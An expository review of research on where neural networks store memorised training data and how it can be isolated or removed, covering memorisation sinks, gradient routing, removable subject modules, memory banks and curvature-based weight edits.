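Suppressing memorisation tends to weaken other learning or move the memorised content somewhere the experimenter isn't looking. The alternative is to let the network memorise text but decide before training which neurons will store it. If switching those neurons off removes the memorised text but leaves the network's general ability intact, memorisation and general ability are separate in location as well as in behaviour.

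### Stories and canaries

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first tested whether such planning is necessary. They trained a language model with 344 million weights on 20,000 short children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times each. In a second version, they attached a canary of random tokens to each repeated story. After training, they used two existing methods to find the neurons most responsible for the repeated text, and switched off a growing share of them. Ideally, this would raise the loss on the repeated text without changing the loss on unseen stories.

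One method, integrated gradients, estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction. It removed the canaries effectively with little damage to the model, but it was much less effective on the ordinary stories and did more damage. The other method, which learns which neurons to prune, struggled with both kinds of text and did more damage when the repeated text was an ordinary story. Experiments that use only canaries may therefore make memorisation look easier to remove than it is. However, there may have been a removable set of neurons that neither method found.

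Ghosal and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the difference. They consider a linear network with two layers of weights, whose product is a matrix *W*. Its inputs have general features, which many texts share, and private features, which identify a single text. *W*\* is the smallest matrix (by the sum of its squared entries) that fits every text except the repeated one, and Δ is the change in output needed to memorise that one. The network could memorise it by adding a term that responds only to its private features. Someone could later delete this term without affecting any other text. The size of this disentangled solution is

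‖*W*\*‖² + ‖Δ‖²

An entangled solution spreads the change over the *k* directions that *W*\* already uses and one new direction. Under the assumptions of the proof, its size is at most

‖*W*\*‖² + (‖Δ‖ + ‖Δ‖²) ÷ (*k* + 1)

If ‖Δ‖ is 2 and *k* is 3, the disentangled solution adds 4 to the size and the entangled one adds at most 1.5. With suitable starting weights and very small steps, gradient descent on such a network converges to the smallest matrix that fits the data, so it does not reach the disentangled solution.

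The proof requires *k* > 2, ‖Δ‖ > 1 and weak existing directions (each with a strength below 1/(2*k*)). It also assumes that an entangled solution of this size exists, which is doubtful because the network must still fit every other text exactly, and changing a direction those texts use would change its output on them. If the other texts fix the network's response to every general feature, only the private features are left for memorising, and the disentangled solution is the smallest. The theorem shows how entanglement could arise, but the experiment with stories is better evidence that it does.

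### Reserving neurons by masking gradients

The obvious remedy is to let repeated text change only certain neurons. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for doing this, also called gradient routing. During training, it multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, so the experimenter can choose which weights each example changes. All neurons still take part in every prediction.

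Ghosal and colleagues applied this to the repeated stories. They worked with the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and contain its hidden neurons. Repeated stories could change only the reserved neurons, and all other stories could change only the remaining neurons. This failed in two ways. Even with all its neurons active, the model predicted unseen stories worse than an ordinary model did, because the remaining neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Switching off the reserved neurons made its predictions even worse, and this damage grew as training went on.

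They attribute the second failure to co-adaptation. Suppose the reserved neurons happen to raise some logit by 0.3 on ordinary text. The general neurons learn to lower it by 0.3 to compensate. When someone deletes the reserved neurons, the correction stays behind and becomes an error. For a simplified linear network, Ghosal and colleagues prove that the output after deletion differs from that of a network never trained on the repeated example by at least

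*Nγ*(1 − *γ*)^*N* *c*²‖*x*‖

where *N* is the number of steps since the reserved neurons last changed, *γ* is the learning rate, *x* is the input and *c* is the lowest similarity between any two inputs. Their informal version of the theorem has the difference growing in proportion to *N*, but the factor (1 − *γ*)^*N* eventually outweighs this. With a learning rate of 0.01, *Nγ*(1 − *γ*)^*N* is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.0004 after 1,000. A small lower bound doesn't mean that the damage fades, but the theorem doesn't predict the steady growth seen in the experiment either.

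The same problem appeared when Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text from a biosecurity benchmark and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the model on web text for 32 steps to repair the damage, and retrained it briefly on two of the biosecurity texts to see how easily the knowledge returned. The loss on biosecurity text was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. The method had localised something specific to the subject, but this was visible only after the repair. Ghosal and colleagues do not describe a repair step, so their test may overstate the lasting harm.

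### Memorisation sinks

The method that Ghosal and colleagues propose instead controls which neurons are active, and leaves the gradients alone:

1. Divide the neurons in each feed-forward layer into shared neurons (70% in the first experiments) and a pool of sink neurons (30%).
2. Give each training sequence an identity, such as a hash of its tokens, and use it to pick a pseudo-random part of the pool, typically 30%.
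3. Whenever that sequence comes up in training, switch on the shared neurons and the sequence's own sinks, switch off all other sinks, and train as usual.
4. After training, switch off all the sinks.

The shared neurons learn from every sequence, including the repeated ones, which avoids the first failure of gradient masking. Each sequence activates a different set of sinks, so the shared neurons can't come to depend on any particular sink, which should prevent co-adaptation. There are far fewer sink neurons than sequences, so each sink is active for many sequences.

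Nothing prevents the shared neurons from memorising. The method relies on forgetting to clear them. Between two appearances of a repeated story, the network trains on other text, and those updates partly erase what it memorised. Shared neurons receive all of these updates, while a sink that is active on 30% of sequences receives only about 30% of them. In a simplified form of the theoretical analysis by Ghosal and colleagues, the amount a group of neurons has memorised by the end of training is proportional to

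*k*(1 − *c*) − *ρ*(*N* − *k*)*εc*

Here *k* is the number of times the repeated sequence appears in *N* steps, *ρ* is the share of other sequences on which the neurons are active, *ε* is the similarity in neuron activity between sequences, and *c* is the probability the network gives to the memorised token (held constant for simplicity). If a sequence appears 100 times in 10,000 steps, and *ε* and *c* are both 0.1, the result is about 60 for sinks with *ρ* = 0.3 and −9 for the shared neurons, where *ρ* = 1, so the shared neurons would retain none of the sequence. Once the sinks predict the sequence well, its loss is low, and further training on it changes the shared neurons little.

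To test this explanation, Ghosal and colleagues trained models on a single story that appeared every 40 steps. Under ordinary training, the loss on the story swung widely as the model learned and forgot it. With sinks, the swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower late in training, which fits the idea that sinks protect memorised content from being overwritten.

#### How much the sinks remove

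In the experiment with 100 repeated stories, an ordinary model's loss on those stories fell close to zero. With its sinks switched off, the new model's loss on them was about two-thirds that of a model that had not memorised them. It predicted unseen stories about as well as the ordinary model, and better than a model trained without the repeated stories. The new model had therefore learned something general from the repetition, and its shared neurons retained it.

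Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on one and two billion tokens. The data was mostly web text, plus 5,000 children's stories repeated several times. After ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of this gap. The loss on unseen stories stayed close to that of ordinary training, and was no higher than that of a model that saw each story only once.

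How much protection this gives depends on whether the aim is to prevent verbatim extraction or to hide which stories the model trained on. Suppose the loss per token is 2.0 on unseen stories and 0.01 on repeated ones. The ordinary model then reproduces a typical 50-token passage from a repeated story with a probability of about 61%. Closing half the gap raises the loss to about 1.0, and the probability drops to about 2 in 10²². Verbatim extraction of an average passage becomes practically impossible, but the remaining difference of 1.0 per token would still make it easy to tell which stories the model had trained on. Some passages could be much better preserved than average, and Ghosal and colleagues did not try to extract text with adversarial prompts.

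The method also requires every repetition of a text to activate the same sinks. The sinks still isolated the memorised stories when 10% of the repetitions had a random identity, but they were much less effective at 50%. If the identity is a hash of the tokens, changing one comma produces a completely different identity. Near-duplicates, which also weakened the goldfish loss, could therefore act as noise unless a developer first groups them. Activating 70% of the pool for each sequence also exposed the sinks to too many updates from other sequences. In small-scale tests, larger models showed a better trade-off between removing memorisation and keeping general ability, but the model with 1.7 billion weights trained on little more than one token per weight, far less than developers normally use.

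### Sinks for individual sources

Switching off the whole pool removes everything in it, and nobody can tell which sinks hold a particular text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, later gave each source of text its own set of sinks, chosen by the source's name, and kept the sinks available after training. They trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles, in seven passes. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, of which 100 were active for any one article, so two articles had an average of only 1.25 sinks in common. To unlearn an article, they activated the sinks of the most similar other article instead of its own.

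They compared the result with a model retrained without the target articles, using fill-in-the-blank questions and the probability of the correct answer relative to plausible wrong ones. On facts the model could have learned only from the removed article, the score fell about as far as in the retrained model. Facts that appeared in several articles survived, as did facts that the retrained model could infer from other knowledge. Two standard unlearning methods, applied to a finished model, damaged its knowledge of related articles about as fast as its knowledge of the target.

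This is stronger evidence than a rise in loss, because the retrained model provides the comparison that counterfactual memorisation requires. The design did not measurably reduce general ability. It averaged 56.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard transformer of the same size. Raising the number of sinks per article from 50 to 250 increased how much the model learned about each article, but had no consistent effect on how much of this remained after the sinks were removed.

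A second experiment tested attacks that the earlier work had not. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on web text, sorted by topic into 5,000 clusters, and on the seven *Harry Potter* books, treated as one more cluster. With the books' sinks turned off, the model behaved like one that had never seen the books. Its loss on their text was similar, and it answered questions about their content about equally well. An automated search for prompts that elicit the text was no more successful, and fine-tuning on part of the books restored the rest no faster. By contrast, fewer than ten steps of fine-tuning undid ordinary unlearning.

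The developer still has to define the sources before training. A request to remove one person's details from thousands of articles would not match any single set of sinks. In the Wikipedia tests, the experimenters supplied the correct article whenever they wanted the model to use its knowledge. A working system would have to choose the right sinks from a user's question. It is also unknown whether the separation survives the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

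### Removable modules for dangerous knowledge

Researchers have developed gradient routing mainly to remove whole subjects of dangerous knowledge from a model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested it on a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only one of the 32 attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. The researchers switched these parts off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated the whole model as usual.

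After the reserved parts were removed, the model predicted biology text worse than models trained without the biology articles, at the same level of general performance. Filtering out whole articles still leaves some biology in the training data, because articles on other subjects also contain it. Cloud and colleagues had earlier described an effect, absorption, that helps with such unlabelled text. Once the reserved neurons predict a subject well, similar text tends to use and update them even without a label. In one of their models, they routed only the token "California" to a single internal dimension, and tokens such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with it.

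Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a bilingual model from which they wanted to remove Spanish. When 144 million Spanish tokens had no label, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would have learned from about 965,000 tokens. This leakage decreased as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. The price of the method on Wikipedia was about 5 to 6% more compute for the same general performance. To test whether the biology was really gone, they fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

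| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning applied to a finished model (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Reserved parts, then deletion | 92 million |

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed the idea into removable modules, so that one model could serve users with different permissions. They gave each feed-forward layer of a model with 800 million weights four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updated the module for that subject and, half the time, the rest of the model, which lets the shared weights keep learning from specialised text. They also switched on a random module for a fifth of the batches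 of general text, which makes the shared weights robust to a module's presence or absence.

They measured performance by the share of an ordinary model's training run needed to reach the same loss, so a lower score on a removed subject means better removal. With complete labels, removing modules gave results close to training a separate, filtered model for each combination of subjects. When only half the training data had labels, the removed subjects scored 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. The match with filtering held from 50 million to 5 billion weights, although they did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports uses in models with up to 32 billion weights.

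However, these experiments separate knowledge by subject and do not separate memorisation from generalisation. A virology module may contain both memorised facts and general principles that let the model answer new questions about viruses. Absorption makes individual texts harder to isolate, because it draws related general knowledge into the reserved neurons. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible where dangerous and useful abilities overlap. In their summary, they add that larger models remain better at the removed subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms, and that Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

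### Facts in a database or a memory bank

A more radical approach keeps facts out of the main network altogether. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) used a language model to add database queries to about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. In "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769", for example, a query for Napoleon's date of birth and the value it returns are inserted before the date. The model is trained to write the query, but the returned value is excluded from the loss. The model can then copy the date from the returned value, so storing it in the weights would do little to reduce the loss. The goldfish loss also excludes tokens, but it selects them without regard to their meaning.

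The database held 54.6 million facts. Zhao and colleagues had models write short biographies and measured the percentage of claims that a trusted source supported:

| Model | Ordinary training | Training with the database |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124 million weights | 10.7% | 20.6% |
| GPT-2 design, 355 million weights | 14.4% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 design, 176 million weights | 10.1% | 30.6% |
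| Llama 2 design, 382 million weights | 14.0% | 31.9% |

Both kinds of model did equally well on five tests of general language understanding. The higher factual scores are unsurprising, because only one kind of model can look up the answers. Deleting entries from the database let the model pass a standard benchmark's test for forgetting without lowering its performance elsewhere, which is more relevant to separation. However, the approach only covers facts that fit the pattern of an entity, a relation and a value, so it doesn't stop a model from memorising a paragraph of a novel. The mark-up can also miss some facts that do fit the pattern.

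*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) keeps the knowledge in weights but loads only the relevant ones. The researchers sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 clusters by topic, then repeatedly divided each cluster into 16 until the fourth and lowest level had 65,536 clusters. Each cluster can have its own block of memory weights, and a document uses one block from each level that has them, together with a small model that is always active. A block at the lowest level trains on an average of one document in 65,536, so unrelated text rarely overwrites it. The same argument about forgetting motivates memorisation sinks.

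The benefit was greatest for rare facts, as the long-tail account of memorisation would suggest. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion weights gave the correct atomic number 17% of the time for the elements mentioned least often in the training data. Adding memory blocks about 10% of its size raised this to 83%. On benchmarks that require specific knowledge, a model with 160 million weights improved from 34.1% to 40.3%. These gains show that additional, rarely updated weights are a good place to store rare facts, but not that the small model has stopped storing facts itself. In the experiments comparing memory designs, Pouransari and colleagues attached the blocks to a model that had already completed ordinary training, so it still contained whatever it had memorised.

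A lookup memory may also help with more than recall. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, which adds a large lookup table to a language model, and compares a version with 27 billion weights to a matched model without the table. At equal pretraining loss, the version with the table did substantially better on tests of handling long texts. These included RULER, which requires finding information within the prompt, a task closer to reading than to recalling training data. One possible explanation is that the table frees other parts of the network for such work, in which case it would be misleading to say that the table affects only memorisation.

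### More experts, better recall

Many current language models have parts that are active only some of the time. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. Developers can therefore add weights with little increase in computation per token. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) concluded that extra experts improve memorisation more than reasoning.

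In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of models on fixed compute budgets, varying the total number of weights, the number active at once and the number of experts chosen per token. Performance on memorisation tasks kept improving as the total number of weights grew. Reasoning was best at an intermediate ratio of training tokens to weights, so adding weights without adding data could eventually make reasoning worse. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned better.

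These results partly separate recall from reasoning in models' behaviour, since total size mainly helps recall while computation per token helps reasoning. Training loss alone would not have revealed the difference. The tasks measure what a model knows and can work out, but a correct answer to a factual question doesn't show which training text the answer came from.

Adding experts also does not put memorised content in a known place. The router sends tokens to whichever experts lower the loss, usually under a constraint that spreads the work evenly. Ghosal and colleagues cite earlier findings that experts tend to specialise in low-level syntactic features and that several experts often learn the same thing. Deleting one expert would therefore be unlikely to remove a particular memorised text, and it could make the model worse at handling ordinary sentences.

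## Looking for separate mechanisms in trained networks

Most networks have no neurons reserved for memorised content, so researchers have to search the trained network to find where it is stored. They usually change one part of the network and test which abilities suffer. The results appear to conflict. Several groups removed most of what a network had memorised with little harm to its other abilities, while others found that memorised answers depend on the same components as correct reasoning.

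### Switching off neurons

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found evidence against the common belief that image classifiers memorise in their last few layers, after the earlier ones have extracted general features. They trained networks with 10% wrong labels, reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network went back to giving nearly all the wrong labels it had been trained on, so the other layers held enough information to reproduce them. When the wrong labels don't return, the test is inconclusive, because the reset layer may have stored them or the retraining may have found a different solution.

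Maini and colleagues then searched for the neurons behind individual predictions. For one image at a time, they switched off the neuron that most supported its label and mattered least to other images, and repeated this until the prediction changed. They had to switch off an average of 5.1 neurons for wrongly labelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The neurons were scattered across the network, and both kinds of image relied on much the same layers.

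Mislabelled images could have lower counts than correctly labelled ones even if the network stored no labels in dedicated neurons. The general features of a mislabelled cat still favour the answer "cat", so the network has to outweigh them to produce the wrong label, and a small disturbance may be enough to change the answer back to "cat". For a correctly labelled image, the general features and any memory of the image favour the same answer.

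They also developed example-tied dropout, a forerunner of memorisation sinks that keeps some neurons active only for particular training images. On CIFAR-10, switching these neurons off after training cut the share of wrong labels the network reproduced from 99.3% to 3.1%, and raised test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the images the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous or unusual, which fits the long-tail account of memorisation.

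*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) tests search methods for language models in two ways. The first test writes new information into a small, known set of weights and checks whether a method finds them. The second switches off the neurons a method has picked and measures how much of a memorised training sequence the model loses. The second test complements the first because it uses sequences the model memorised by itself, whose true location is unknown, rather than information planted in a known but artificial location. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), methods based on pruning did well, but removing the neurons they found often disrupted other memorised sequences. Ghosal and colleagues took their two search methods from Chang and colleagues when they compared canaries with natural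 stories.

Similar doubts apply to how networks store facts. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that later work questions whether changing so-called knowledge neurons acts on the place where a fact is stored or works through more diffuse mechanisms.

### Neurons that tip the choice between two answers

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained models on questions with both a memorised and a reasoned answer. In one task, a short text states that Rose is an eagle, that Rose is crimson and that Vicky is an eagle, then asks for Vicky's colour. The text implies crimson, but the training data might have linked Vicky with red. The other task is to add four numbers. When the third and fourth numbers formed one of ten particular pairs, the training target was an arbitrary code instead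 of the sum.

They stopped training while the models still gave both kinds of answer. Reordering the sentences, or swapping the first two numbers, sometimes switched a model from one kind to the other. By comparing the model's internal activations in such pairs, they found the neurons whose activity best predicted the kind of answer, mostly in later layers. They then shifted those neurons' activations while the model was answering:

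| Model and source of the neurons | Task | Switched from memorised to reasoned | Switched from reasoned to memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Colours | 83.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-2 | Addition | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | Colours | 65.9% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | Addition | 92.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.2, neurons from the addition task | Colours | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.2, neurons from the colour task | Addition | 15.4% | 9.3% |

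The neurons also worked, though somewhat less well on the whole, in a copy of Llama fine-tuned again with a different random seed. They transferred poorly from colours to addition, which counts against the existence of a general set of memorisation neurons.

The control experiment is weaker than it looks because the random shifts broke the model. It shifted the same number of randomly chosen neurons by random amounts, and the model never switched to the other answer, but in every case its output was neither of the two answers. A fairer control would use shifts that leave the output coherent.

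Neurons that influence the choice between two answers also need not store either one. The model may compute both, with these neurons affecting only which one it gives. In the addition task, the test sums were new combinations containing a familiar pair, so a model that gave the code was applying a learned rule ("this pair means this code") to unseen inputs, which is a kind of generalisation.

### Removing directions of low curvature

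Memorised content may lie in combinations of weights instead of individual neurons. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) look for such combinations, or directions, by measuring curvature. Curvature is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move along a direction. For a single memorised example, it is high in some directions because a small change to the weights along them spoils recall. But different examples depend on different directions, so the high curvature mostly disappears when averaged over a large dataset.

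Suppose each of 1,000 memorised examples has a private direction with a curvature of 100 for that example and zero for the others. Averaged over all the examples, the curvature in each private direction is 0.1. A direction shared by every example, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average curvature of 1. Averaging over the dataset therefore leaves the memorising directions nearly flat compared with the shared ones.

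Computing the curvature exactly would take a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the model. Merullo and colleagues use an established approximation, K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller matrices for each weight matrix *W*:

*A* = E[*aa*ᵀ] and *G* = E[*gg*ᵀ]

Here *a* is the input to the weight matrix, *g* is the gradient of the loss at its output, and E is the average over a sample of text. If *v*ⱼ is an eigenvector of *A* with eigenvalue *μ*ⱼ, and *u*ᵢ an eigenvector of *G* with eigenvalue *λ*ᵢ, the pair defines one direction in the weights, with an approximate curvature of *λ*ᵢ*μ*ⱼ. The weight matrix is a sum of such directions:

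*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, where *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ

The edit ranks the pairs by curvature, keeps the highest-ranked pairs that together account for a set share of the total, and sets *C*ᵢⱼ to zero for the rest. In OLMo 2 7B, the edit covered two weight matrices in each of three feed-forward layers and kept 60% of the curvature.

They compared this with two other edits. One removes the weakest components of a weight matrix without measuring curvature (singular-value truncation). The other, BalancedSubnet, is an unlearning method that learns from a list of memorised passages which weights to switch off. The training passages had suffixes of 48 tokens, and the quotations had suffixes of 8:

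| Measure | Original model | Low curvature removed | Weakest components removed | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

The curvature edit also suppressed most of the quotations, which weren't used to choose its settings. This suggests that the removed directions support recitation in general. However, simple truncation did about as well in this model, so the result doesn't show that curvature is the only way to find these directions. In a smaller model with a billion weights, the curvature edit left 27.7% of the quotations intact, while truncation left 39.6%. The edit doesn't need a list of memorised passages, but the researchers used one to decide which layers to edit.

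Some of the memorised text survived the edit. Given the opening words of the first *Harry Potter* book, the edited model still produced "Privet Drive", then added "London" and continued the original sentence. Shifting the position of the prompts raised the average length of exact recitation from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memorised text, and they expect it to resurface with further training.

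#### Which abilities survive

The edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Kind of task | Share of original performance retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

Accuracy at evaluating logical expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. On one of these problems, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on factual questions fell most for the rarest facts. It dropped by 78% for naming who runs a given company and barely changed for naming a country's largest city.

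Goodfire, the company behind *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, connects the paper to AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion that developers should strip knowledge from models and keep a "cognitive core". The drop in arithmetic performance shows how hard it is to say what belongs in such a core. The model may have memorised many small sums, or it may calculate by a general method that needs precise weights but is used in only a small part of the training text, which would also give those weights low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

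BalancedSubnet suppressed the training passages almost as well as the curvature edit, at a similar perplexity, but the model's GSM8K score fell only to 61.0%. Its accuracy on PopQA's factual questions fell from 80.7% to 77.9%, compared with 59.8% after the curvature edit. A model can therefore lose those passages without losing so much arithmetic and factual knowledge, and the low-curvature directions must contain more than recitation. BalancedSubnet is an imperfect alternative, though, because it left most of the quotations intact and often replaced memorised text with nonsense, such as the word "measure" repeated many times.

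### When the separation depends on the data

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) examined when this approach works. Fisher information measures how sensitive a network's output is to small changes in its weights, and K-FAC approximates it. They computed the Fisher information exactly for each layer of a small image classifier, then kept only the most sensitive directions in that layer.

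The first network was trained on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. With about 45 directions kept in the first layer, its accuracy on real images was close to its maximum, but it gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their training labels. In the last layer, no cut-off separated accuracy on real images from recall of the noise labels.

Wrong labels on real photographs were harder to isolate. In one late layer, the separation was clear when the Fisher information was calculated from correctly labelled images only, and weaker when mislabelled images were included. When all the layers were edited together, the separation broke down unless the mislabelled images had been left out of the calculation, which requires already knowing which labels are wrong.

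The contributions of individual images suggest why. In the first layer, real photographs contributed mainly to the sensitive directions and noise images to the insensitive ones. Mislabelled photographs contributed in the same proportion as correctly labelled ones across the whole range of sensitivity. A mislabelled photograph of a cat still looks like a cat, so the network presumably processes it with the same general features as a correctly labelled one.

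Bernstein and colleagues also analysed a linear model in which each example has *r* useful features and *d* random ones that act as its barcode. After fitting *n* examples with noisy labels, deleting the weights on the barcode lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

*V* × *d* ÷ (*n* − *r* − *d* − 1)

where *V* is the variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples and 10 useful features, the gain is about 0.11*V* for a barcode of 100 features and 0.68*V* for one of 400. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which features are barcodes. If a useful feature is weak enough, it becomes mixed with the barcode directions, and the edit deletes both. With few wrong labels, it is then best to delete nothing. The loss of rare facts in OLMo may have a similar cause, since a rarely mentioned fact is useful but has little weight in an average over the training text.

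In another experiment, a small transformer had to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. It was trained on a limited set of rules, and it first learned to handle new rules, then memorised the training set and got worse at new rules. Keeping only the sensitive directions in one feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules but reduced performance on the memorised ones. The same edit to the attention layer in that block reduced performance on both. Some of the general ability had therefore remained in the weights while memorisation interfered with it.

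### A direction between reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, leave the weights alone and change a model's activations as it answers. They recorded the activations at the last token of two sets of questions. One set called for reasoning, such as the value of (5 + 2) × 3, and the other for knowledge, such as the capital of the United States. They define the direction *r* as the difference between the averages:

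*r* = mean activation on reasoning questions − mean activation on knowledge questions

Adding *αr* to the activations makes them more like those for reasoning questions if *α* is positive, and more like those for knowledge questions if *α* is negative.

They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using positive values on reasoning benchmarks and negative ones on knowledge benchmarks. The largest gain was on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, where Gemma 2 9B went from 29.2% to 44.7%. Gains on GSM8K were between 0.8 and 4.1 points. Some of these improvements may only make up for poor prompting. OLMo 2 7B scored 11.5% on GSM8K before the intervention and 12.3% after, whereas Merullo and colleagues measured 67.5% for a model of the same name and size without intervention.

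A comparison of GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic bears more closely on memorisation. GSM-Symbolic contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with the numbers and other details changed. Positive values of *α* improved performance on both benchmarks. Negative values harmed performance on GSM-Symbolic more than on GSM8K, where slightly suppressing the reasoning direction even helped. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models may have seen GSM8K in training and answered some of its questions from memory.

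This is plausible, but they didn't check the training data or compare models trained with and without the questions. They define memorisation as a failure to generalise to altered questions, and they leave open whether this has the same mechanism as counterfactual memorisation. They derived the direction by contrasting kinds of question, not seen and unseen examples, so it could separate questions that require several steps from those that require one, even in a model that had trained on none of them.

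### Memorised errors that depend on correct reasoning

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied small transformers whose training they controlled completely. The models learned either to add two four-digit numbers or to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which requires working out that Adam's mentor is Drew, then recalling that Drew has a crush on Helen. In the main experiments, 5% of the training answers were wrong. The models learned these errors and still answered nearly all unseen questions correctly.

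The addition model learned the correct rule first, and for a time gave the right sums even for training examples with false answers. Later it began to memorise the false answers. Once it had, Du and colleagues passed each layer's activations straight to the output stage to see which first digit of the answer ranked highest. Near the end of the network, this was the correct digit for about half of the memorised examples and the false one for about a tenth. One layer later, it was the false digit for nearly all of them, so the model was still calculating the right answer before replacing it.

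They then traced each model's circuits, the smallest sets of connections that reproduce a given behaviour almost completely. In the two-step task, the circuit for correct answers to unseen questions appeared to be contained in the larger circuit for memorised errors. Overlap alone is weak evidence of dependence, since any answer requires the model to read the names in the question, so they also removed the intermediate name ("Drew") from the activations. A model that had simply linked the question to its false answer wouldn't need this name. The probability of the memorised answer nevertheless fell substantially, though less than that of correct answers to unseen questions.

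Neuron activity in the addition model shows how such a combination can work. One neuron in an upper layer normally responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The model had memorised 3536 + 4028 = 6108, although the true sum is 7564. The neuron's activation on this example was 2.07 before the model memorised the error and 0.18 afterwards, while its general pattern of responses stayed largely the same. The error was therefore a small exception within an existing calculation, and it was spread over many neurons.

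Du and colleagues could still undo the memorisation selectively by replacing the feed-forward activations in the upper layers with those from an earlier checkpoint. Recall of the false answers dropped sharply, and accuracy on unseen sums returned to 100%. This required a checkpoint from before the model had memorised anything, which is rarely available in a usable form for a large model that learns and memorises throughout training.

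### Why some studies find separation and others overlap

The kind of memorised content explains only part of the disagreement. With arbitrary labels, memorisation was separate from generalisation in the image classifiers but overlapped with it in *Reason to Rote*. Results for verbatim text were also mixed. The curvature edit suppressed most recitation, but the earlier transplant experiments traced much of it to components that serve language modelling in general.

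The circuit and transplant experiments also tested something different from the edits. They tested what recall needs, while the edits tested whether some change could damage recall and spare general ability. Recall can depend on a network's general circuit and still be damaged separately. If the general circuit lies inside the memorising one, damage to the shared part should harm both abilities, and damage to the extra part should harm only recall. The addition model behaved this way, and the curvature edit also worked in this direction. None of these experiments removed a general ability and left recitation intact, as a double dissociation would require. Steering models towards memorised answers doesn't meet that requirement, because it changes which answer a model gives without showing that the model can no longer reason.

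How cleanly an edit works depends more on the memorised content. Noise images share almost nothing with real photographs, and the network's memory of them was the easiest to isolate. Mislabelled photographs share their features with correctly labelled ones. Verbatim text is probably a mixture of memorised and predictable parts. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) tries to distinguish guessed from recalled passages by training a separate classifier on the attention weights of Pythia models, but it leaves out the feed-forward layers, which most of the edits changed.

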